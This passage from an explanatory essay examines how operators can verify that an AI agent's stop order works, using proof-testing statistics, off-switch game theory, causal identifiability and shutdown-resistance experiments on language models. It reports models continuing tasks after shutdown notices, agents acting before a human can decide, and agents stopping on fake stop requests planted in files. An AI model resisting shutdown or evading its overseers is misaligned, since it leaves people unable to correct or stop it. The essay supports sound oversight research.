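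The count of successful drills is only as reliable as the operator's ability to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the console displays "stopped" while a second program continues the agent's work, the operator will record a failed drill as a success.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which rules out Moore's counting machines. It also assumes that real orders come under the same mix of conditions as the drills. Suppose 30 of the operator's 299 successful drills took place on an overloaded network. The 1 percent limit applies to real orders if about one in ten of them meets an overloaded network. If real trouble always overloads the network, only those 30 drills are relevant, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. If none of the drills took place on an overloaded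 network, they set no limit for that case.

### Faults that appear between drills

If a relay seizes two days after a drill, nobody will notice until the next drill or the next emergency. Engineers in chemical plants have long dealt with this problem, because a shutdown valve may stand open for years before anyone needs it to close. They follow the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and call such a drill a proof test. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the probability of a hidden dangerous fault grows until somebody finds and repairs the fault.

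Suppose a component develops such faults at a constant rate of λ per hour. If it worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is about λt, as long as this is small. The probability therefore climbs from 0 just after one test to λτ just before the next, where τ is the time between tests. Its average is

λτ/2.

Suppose the rate is one fault per million hours, or about one in 114 years. With yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours) the average is 0.0044, so the component would be broken in about one in 230 emergencies occurring at random moments. With monthly tests the average is 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. The fault rate is the same in both cases, but faults stay hidden for less time with monthly tests.

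Under the rule of three, establishing a figure like 0.0044 by testing one component would take more than 680 yearly tests without a failure, so engineers estimate λ from the histories of many similar parts. A new AI agent has no such history, and its software doesn't wear out at a steady rate. An update, a new password or a network change is more likely to break the stop order than the passing of a month, so it makes sense to hold a drill after each change as well as at regular intervals.

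The formula λτ/2 assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that such a test takes place under the same conditions as a real demand and reveals every hidden dangerous fault without creating new ones, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

HSE lists several reasons why proof tests miss faults. Testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Engineers can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or can't test them without exposing workers to toxic or flammable materials. Some kinds of failure have no direct test. Sometimes the test method is too weak, for example when a backup hides the fault. If either of two relays can cut the agent's power, a drill that checks only whether the power went off will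 still pass after one relay has failed.

A common compromise is the partial stroke test, in which a shutdown valve closes by perhaps 15 or 20 percent and then reopens. This usually shows whether the valve is stuck, without stopping the plant. But it doesn't show that the valve would close fully and hold back the flow. An operator who pauses one of the agent's minor jobs is running a similar test. The pause shows that orders reach the agent, but not that the agent would give up its main job or that everything it has started would end.

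Missed faults limit the benefit of frequent testing. In an example by Rausand and Lundteigen, the tests can reveal 80 percent of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The average probability of failure is then

0.8 × λτ/2 + 0.2 × λT/2,

where T is the 87,600 hours between overhauls. With the same λ as before and yearly tests, this is 0.0123, nearly three times the figure for perfect tests. Monthly tests would lower it only to 0.0091, because the faults that the tests can't reveal contribute 0.0088 either way. An operator in this position would gain more from a better drill than from extra drills of the same kind.

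### An AI that shares the operator's goals

The stakes don't affect whether a relay fails, but an AI agent may defer to a human in one situation and act alone in another, even if both want exactly the same thing.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a simple model called the off-switch game. An AI can take a proposed action immediately, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action. Only the human knows whether the action would be good. If the human is rational and the AI's only objective is the human's payoff, the AI never loses anything by leaving the decision to the human.

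*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) keeps the shared payoff but lets each player know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a human asks an AI to write code that deletes some files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether its code is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both players the payoff below, and not running it gives both 0.

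| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 can't tell which code they have, and running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they switch the AI off. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and lets the AI go ahead. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When asked, the human can then infer that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can achieve. Under this plan the human never gets a chance to stop legacy code, although stopping it on version 2.0 would have given them a payoff of 0 instead of −1.

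Suppose the human drills the off switch 59 times, always with modern code, and each time the AI waits and the drill succeeds. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about 5 percent, but with legacy code the AI would have acted before the human could decide anything.

Giving the human more information doesn't always make the AI wait more. In a second example, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI is equally likely to have written type A or type B code.

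| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by waiting with both types of code. The human lets it proceed on version 2.0 and switches it off otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, always waiting yields 7/6. But running code A without asking and waiting with code B yields 4/3, because the human can now reject code B on version 1.0 and accept it on the other two versions. The AI therefore defers less to the better-informed human. An operator who improved their dashboard after a series of successful drills might need to repeat them, even if nobody had changed the agent's software or the off switch.

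Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is among the best plans. But if the AI can share only part of what it has observed, it may wait less than if it could share nothing.

Garber and colleagues argue that this can be a problem even though the AI goes ahead only when doing so raises the human's own average payoff. A payoff function may not capture everything a person wants, so an AI that maximises it could avoid shutdown at the person's expense. The researchers also acknowledge that their game lasts only one round, that asking the human carries no penalty, and that situations like their examples may be rare in practice. The game refutes the general claim that an AI with the right goals will always defer to a rational human, but it doesn't show how often real systems face such a choice.

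### Language models told to shut down

A language model may also detect that a drill is a test and behave differently than it would after a real order. Even apart from this, experiments have found that compliance can depend heavily on how an order is worded and where it appears.

Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), the most comprehensive available when he wrote. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and partway through told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

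Those models had no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task brought the rate to 67 percent. Adding that this instruction took priority over any other brought it to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment from 2025 on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses a stricter standard, which counts anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Each wording had 1,000 runs:

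| Instruction about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Compliance comes before every other instruction, with an explanation of what to do | 100% |

Compliance stayed at 100 percent when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions. The researchers conclude that the models had been unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

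By the rule of three, a perfect score in 1,000 runs of this experiment puts the failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only for that wording and that task. The same model on the same task failed 93 percent of the time when it had no instruction about shutdown. More runs with the clear wording would have lowered the 0.3 percent limit without telling an operator how often the model fails when it has no such instruction.

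Thorstad accepts that Schlatter's study shows some resistance in some leading systems, but argues that it provides little reason to expect resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. His four reasons are that:

- Continuing with the maths problems would not have caused any significant harm.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- The problem lies largely with Grok 4, and most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
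- Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in Google DeepMind's experiment.

These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from failures on maths problems. The last is less comforting to someone who has to rely on a stop order, because an operator in an emergency may not give the clearest instructions. The first reason also applies to encouraging results, because if failures on a harmless task tell us little about a dangerous one, successes on it tell us little too.

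### Newer results on more tasks

*ShutdownMod* partly answers the objection about a single task. It inserted stop requests into 50 software-repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 50 recorded sessions of developers at work (SWE-chat). It tested seven recent models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. In separate runs on the first two sets, with 300 responses per model on each set, the models had no such check.

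The table gives the percentage of requests with which each model did not comply.

| Model | Repair, check | Repair, no check | Command line, check | Command line, no check | Developer sessions, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
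| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Most of the failure rates with a signature check are low, which supports Thorstad's view that models usually comply with a clear request. But in the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the check had confirmed the request.

The wording of the request also affected compliance. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7 percent of plain requests to stop and 0.3 percent of notices that the task had been cancelled. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 percent of plain requests. In the command-line tasks without a signature check, the noncompliance rate was 31.1 percent for a request that cited a nearly exhausted budget and 3.1 percent for one that cited a human overseer.

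Fable 5's results show that a clean record can be misleading. With the signature check, it complied with all of the roughly 3,000 requests in the command-line tasks. If those requests were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.1 percent. But they came from only 50 tasks, and a model that complies at one point in a task is likely to comply at the next. If each task counts as a single drill, the limit is 5.8 percent. Without the check, its failure rate in the same 50 tasks was 23 percent. Neither limit applies to that condition, because both were calculated from requests made with the check.

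### Stopping for the wrong person

Drills of the stop order test only whether an agent stops when it should, so an agent that stops for anybody would pass them all. *ShutdownMod* therefore also tested models with fake stop requests, planted in files and query results that they read during command-line tasks. The models had no signature check available, and the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12 and Fable 5 in one. Qwen, which had the worst record with genuine requests, never stopped.

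Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, measure a similar trade-off in twelve models. In one test, a user tells the model to act and accept a lower payoff, which shows whether people can exploit it. In the other, the user tells it to wait and give up a higher payoff, which shows whether people can stop it. Seven models mostly followed both instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped without being exploitable.

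A signature check is a promising way to avoid this trade-off, since it gives the agent a reason to treat the operator's order differently from a stranger's. But it also adds another way for a real order to fail. If the operator's key expires, the order will look fake, so a drill should use the same key and channel as an emergency would.

Even a perfect score on *ShutdownMod* would cover only part of what an operator needs. The benchmark presents recorded histories and doesn't carry out the model's commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish that any program has ended. The tests also begin when the request to stop arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant.

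## Which assumptions can take the place of a trial?

Some stop orders could do too much damage to test. If an agent runs a glass furnace, a shutdown may let the glass set and ruin the furnace. Other orders, such as one that erases the agent's program, can't be tested beforehand because a successful trial would leave no agent to stop. An operator who can't test an order can infer what it would do only by adding assumptions to the record of the agent's behavior.

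Assumptions help by ruling out models that could otherwise be true. In *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) call an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same observations also imply the same effect. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) use the same idea to show that an assumption is too weak, by finding two models that satisfy it and fit the same observations but imply different answers. Model W and Model F are such a pair for the 1,000-day record unless an assumption excludes one of them.

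### Reading the circuit or the code

The most direct approach is to inspect the equipment. Suppose an engineer traces the wire from the operator's console to a relay and finds that a stop signal opens the relay and cuts the agent's power. This finding supplies the agent's state when H = 0, which the record lacks, and excludes Model F.

Shpitser and Pearl note that someone who knew every mechanism, and how likely each background condition was, could calculate counterfactuals directly. They could then answer questions that no number of trials can settle, such as how likely it is that a stop on Tuesday would have kept the clinic's power on. Shpitser and Pearl add that people rarely know the mechanisms so precisely.

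An inspection also shows only how the parts behave separately. To draw a conclusion about the whole, we need to assume that each equation stays the same when somebody intervenes on another variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that real systems don't always satisfy it. For example, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or how they report their symptoms.

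Electrical parts can break the assumption too. Suppose the relay reliably interrupts 5 amps on a test bench, but the agent's servers draw a direct current of 40 amps, which keeps flowing across the open contacts as an arc. The stop order then fails even though the wiring diagram and the bench test are both correct. The contacts stay closed on all 1,000 quiet days, so the problem doesn't show up in the log. An engineer could find it without issuing a stop order by measuring the current with a meter and comparing it with the relay's rating.

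Reading the code works less well for the agent's own decision. An engineer can read the program that delivers an order to a language model, but can't find the model's response in any single line, because it depends on billions of numbers. To calculate the response, the engineer has to run the model on the order, which is a trial on a copy.

Sometimes we know that a variable's direct causes completely determine it, but not how. In one example from *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024), a person may know that the country determines the driving age without knowing the age in each country. Chen and Darwiche prove that this kind of knowledge makes some effects identifiable that otherwise would not be.

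Assuming determinism rules out the models between W and F, such as one in which the order works six times in ten. It doesn't show which of the two is correct, because the order completely determines the agent's state in both. But it does make each trial much more informative. If the order, the network and the current job completely determine the agent's state, one successful order on a quiet network between jobs shows that every later order in those conditions will work. Without that assumption, it takes 299 successes with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

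### A proof about a model

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has some property. For a stop order, the property might be that an order given in any state the system can reach leads to a shutdown at the next step. If the model is small, a program can check every state.

Suppose the network is either quiet or overloaded, and the agent is either in the middle of a job or between jobs. In this model, an order could arrive in any of four states, and the relay's rule produces a shutdown in all four. The proof therefore covers orders that nobody has ever given, which a record of days without orders could not do.

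If the engineers add the operator's login to the model, as either valid or expired, the model has eight states, and a stop order has no effect in the four where the login has expired. The property is false in this larger model. The first proof was correct, but it was about a system whose login never expires. An operator whose login expired on day 40 could therefore have a valid proof that the stop order works and still be unable to stop the agent.

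So we can use a proof to decide between W and F only if the model includes whatever would make the order fail. The log can show some mistakes in a model. If the log contains a state in which the agent runs while the relay is open, and the model has no such state, the model is wrong. But the log won't show that the model leaves out the login, because nobody tries to log in on a quiet day. Somebody has to think of the login and look up its expiry date.

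### Knowing what affects what

A causal graph contains less information than a set of equations. An arrow from one variable to another means the first may affect the second directly, and a missing arrow means it does not.

Even so, a graph can be very useful when there have been some orders. Suppose the operator orders more stops when the network is overloaded, and an overload also makes orders more likely to fail. The record for 1,000 days is:

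| Network | Days | Orders | Orders that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Overloaded | 200 | 80 | 40 |

Only 60 of the 100 orders worked, but most of them came on overloaded days. If the network is the only common cause of the orders and the agent's state, we can find the effect of an imposed order by weighting the success rate in each condition by how common that condition is:

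P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = (1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9.

Without the graph, the same record would support only a range from 0.06 to 0.96.

Emadi proves that a calculation of this type answers every question about interventions if the graph is known, the noise affecting each variable is independent of the rest, and every combination of values has a positive probability. A fixed program can then compute all the answers from the observations and the graph, so the missing information shrinks to a constant number of bits, however many variables there are.

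A command that nobody gives violates the last condition, positivity. The calculation needs the success rate of orders on each kind of day, and on the 1,000 quiet days this is zero out of zero. Chen and Darwiche prove more generally that if the graph has a path of arrows from an action to an outcome, and nothing guarantees that the action ever occurs, the graph and the observations don't determine the action's effect. According to *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022), Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2006 that it can be enough for the action to have a positive probability given its observed direct causes. Such weaker versions of positivity don't help here, because a stop order that never occurs has probability zero whatever we condition on.

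A graph can still be enough to establish F. If no path of arrows leads from the stop order to the agent, perhaps because nobody connected the cable, the order can't change anything and W is false. But without positivity, a graph can't establish W, because an arrow from the order to the agent only permits an effect and so is compatible with F.

Researchers often assume faithfulness when they infer a graph from data, but the assumption is unreliable for this record. Faithfulness means that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies that they are. The order never varies on the 1,000 quiet days, and a constant is independent of everything, so faithfulness would imply that there is no arrow from the order to the agent, which favours F. By the same reasoning, the warning light would have no influence on the operator. Wang and colleagues mention deterministic relationships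 as one way for faithfulness to fail, and this record is an extreme case.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Hidden common causes keep the gap open even if orders are frequent. In an example by Emadi, translated here to the stop order, the operator orders a stop on half of all days. The agent shuts down on half of the days with an order and half of the days without one. A hidden factor influences both the order and the agent's response, giving four equally likely kinds of day:

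| Kind of day | Order given? | First model: the agent would stop | Second model: the agent would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | never | with or without an order |
| 2 | no | with or without an order | only if ordered |
| 3 | yes | only if ordered | only if ordered |
| 4 | yes | only if not ordered | never |

Both models have the same graph, including the hidden cause, and produce the same record, in which every combination of order and shutdown occurs. But if somebody imposed an order every day, the agent would stop on half of all days in the first model and on three quarters in the second.

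This gap would close if we assumed that, once an order arrives, nothing hidden affects whether the agent shuts down. Chen and Darwiche consider constraints of this kind, under which an outcome doesn't depend on a hidden factor when the treatment has one particular value. The success rate of past orders would then equal the probability that an imposed order works. For the earlier record of 20 successful stops in 1,000 days, that probability would be 1 instead of anywhere from 0.02 to 1.00, leaving sampling error aside. The assumption excludes the agent that stops only because it has finished its job. But to justify it, an engineer would need something like a relay that cuts the power whatever the agent is doing, so the argument again depends on knowing the mechanism.

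Data can refute some mistaken graphs. For example, if a graph has no connection between the network and the warning sensor, their readings should not rise and fall together. But a graph with an arrow from the order to the agent fits any pattern of orders and shutdowns, with or without a hidden common cause, so records of those two variables alone cannot show that such a cause exists.

### Systems like this one

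Another approach is to use trials of similar systems. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example from DeepMind, using small neural networks trained to move around simple grid worlds. One world has two rooms, each with a red and a green pill, and at the start one room's gate opens at random. The researchers assume that every agent is one of two types, one that prefers red pills and one that prefers green. After seeing an unknown agent take a red pill, they ask which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened.

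Their answer is that it would have taken a red pill with probability 0.992. They trained one agent of each type to learn how such agents behave, and treated the two types as equally likely beforehand. The red pill raises the probability that the unknown agent loves red to 0.996. If such agents take red 99.6 percent of the time in either room, and the other type does so 0.4 percent of the time, the answer is

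(0.996 × 0.996) + (0.004 × 0.004) ≈ 0.992.

The probability depends heavily on which types we include. If we add a third, equally likely type that prefers red in the room that opened and green in the other, the probability falls to about 0.50, because the observation fits this type and the red-loving type equally well. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on prior knowledge of a population of agents, and that such claims aren't meaningful without a suitable reference class.

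Similar behaviour is a poor basis for choosing the class. In another of their experiments, two agents each found a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze about 99 percent of the time. One had trained only in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's position. When the researchers set the pill's position independently of the floor, that agent found the pill in about half of all runs, while the other still found it in 99.6 percent. An analyst who grouped agents by their success in ordinary mazes would have put these two in the same class.

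For a new AI system, the reference class might be exact copies, earlier versions, or all recent models. The broadest class is not very informative because recent models differ widely. In the *ShutdownMod* tests on command-line tasks without a signature check, the rate at which seven recent models failed to comply with stop requests ranged from 3.7 to 47.5 percent. The average was about 17 percent, and no model was within 5 points of it.

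Exact copies are much better evidence, but the operator has to know that they are exact. Suppose 500 copies all stopped when ordered, and the operator is 90 percent sure that this agent still has the same program and equipment. If it doesn't, the operator thinks the order has an even chance of working. The overall probability is then about 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, and further trials of the copies could hardly raise it. Comparing the program files byte by byte would help more. Copies that respond differently to the order show that the class is too broad, but matching responses don't prove that this agent belongs in it.

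### The shorter description

If two models fit equally well, many people prefer the simpler one. A common way to make this preference exact is to give each model a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description, so that each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of a model.

The equations for W ("S = H") and F ("S = 1") have the same number of symbols, so which is simpler depends on how we encode them. Suppose a company has 1,024 devices, and its engineers describe them in a language where every device obeys its console unless it is on a list of exceptions. W needs no entry on the list, while F needs one to name the agent, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. The odds are therefore 1,024 to 1 in favour of W. They reverse if the language instead assumes that every device *ignores* its console unless listed.

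Emadi uses the standard theorem that changing to another general-purpose language alters the length of any shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. Enough evidence will usually outweigh a fixed difference, but the 1,000 quiet days, or a million more like them, are equally probable under W and F, so the choice of language permanently decides between the two.

The same difficulty arises with real programs as with equations. If F is true because nobody wrote a stop routine, the agent's program is shorter in F than in W, so simplicity favours F. If F is true because a working system has developed a fault, simplicity favours W, because describing F requires describing the working system and then the fault. For example, recording that the login expired on one particular day out of 1,000 takes about 10 extra bits.

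Emadi's switches and machines show the problem on a larger scale. All the possible wirings fit the same observations, and two are especially easy to describe. With "no wires", forcing a switch off never affects a machine, while with "every wire", it always turns every machine off.

Nothing in the record could show that the simpler model is false, because both models fit the record equally well. Engineers could check how often the simpler model turned out to be right for other devices, but they would then be assuming that this device is similar to those.

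### An order that never backfires

Monotonicity is the assumption that an order never makes a shutdown less likely. In its day-by-day form, if the agent would shut down on a given day without an order, it would also shut down that day with one. This assumption seems modest, and it can narrow the range for the 20 successful stops in 1,000 days.

Let *a* be the share of all days on which the agent shut down without an order. Monotonicity implies that it would also have shut down on those days if the operator had ordered a stop. We can therefore add *a* to the lower limit:

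0.02 + a ≤ P(S=0 | do(H=0)) ≤ 1.00.

In the original record, the agent kept running on all 980 days without an order, so *a* is zero and the range is still 0.02 to 1.00. If it had shut down by itself on 100 of those days, the range would be 0.12 to 1.00. With 490 such days, it would be 0.51 to 1.00.

These higher limits are less useful than they look, because an agent that often shuts down by itself will often be off after an order, whether or not the order did anything. An order can raise the probability of a shutdown by anywhere from 0 to 1 − *a*, so its largest possible effect shrinks as *a* grows. Monotonicity also can't exclude Model F, in which the order does nothing, because such an order never makes a shutdown less likely.

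Monotonicity doesn't settle the example with the hidden cause either. It excludes the first model, in which the agent would stop on one kind of day only if nobody ordered it to. But if we change the model so that the agent would never stop on that kind of day, the new model satisfies monotonicity, fits the same record and still gives one half.

The assumption supports stronger conclusions when trials have already shown what happens on average. In the clinic example, a power cut was equally likely with or without a stop order, and trials could not show whether a stop on Tuesday would have prevented one. If stopping the agent never causes a power cut, it never prevents one either, because the two rates are equal. That would settle the question about Tuesday, but it requires assuming that line B never fails while line A is working.

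An ordinary power button can violate monotonicity if pressing it during a shutdown cancels the shutdown, because an order to shut down could then keep an agent running that was about to stop. Trials could reveal this if the agent shut down less often with an imposed order than without one. An ordinary log of orders and shutdowns can't reveal it, because some monotone model always fits the log.

### Inspecting one link and testing another

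The table compares the five assumptions for a record that contains no stop orders.

| Assumption | Can it exclude Model F? | How it can be false | What could show that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes, if it covers every link | The parts behave differently together, or the model leaves something out. | Measurements or log entries that contradict the model |
| Known causal graph | No, though a missing path excludes W | The graph lacks an arrow or a hidden common cause. | Some connections in the data that the graph rules out |
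| Similar systems | It can make F improbable. | The agent differs from the others in a way that matters. | Different program files, or mixed results among the others |
| Simplicity | Only if the modelling language favours W | The true model has a longer description. | Nothing in the record |
| Monotonicity | No | An order can cancel a shutdown. | Trials with fewer shutdowns after an order |

Engineers can often avoid relying on one assumption for the whole system. Suppose the furnace operator's order travels from the console over a network to a relay, which cuts the agent's power. Nobody can test the whole chain without ruining the furnace. But the engineers can disconnect the signal wire from the relay and attach it to a lamp. They then overload the network, since the operator expects trouble to do the same, and send 299 orders. The lamp lights every time, so the 95 percent upper limit on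 the failure rate of this link is 1 percent. (The operator has no working stop order while the lamp is connected, so somebody has to stand by the main switch.)

These trials would have gone the same way if the relay had been faulty, so the engineers inspect it. They confirm that its contacts can interrupt the agent's current and that the wiring diagram shows no other power supply. They think there is a 2 percent chance that they have missed something. The probability that at least one of the two links fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the faults tend to occur together. If the 1 percent limit is right, an order should work at least 97 percent of the time. That figure rests partly on a statistical limit and partly on the engineers' judgement, so it is less secure than the same figure from trials of the whole chain.

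More trials with the lamp would add little, because most of the remaining doubt concerns the relay. Even 2,995 successes would only raise the figure from 97 to 97.9 percent. The engineers would do better to check the wiring diagram against a power meter. If the line through the relay carries 300 watts while the servers' own sensors report 450, the agent has a second supply and would probably survive the order. They can take both readings on a quiet day, with the furnace running.
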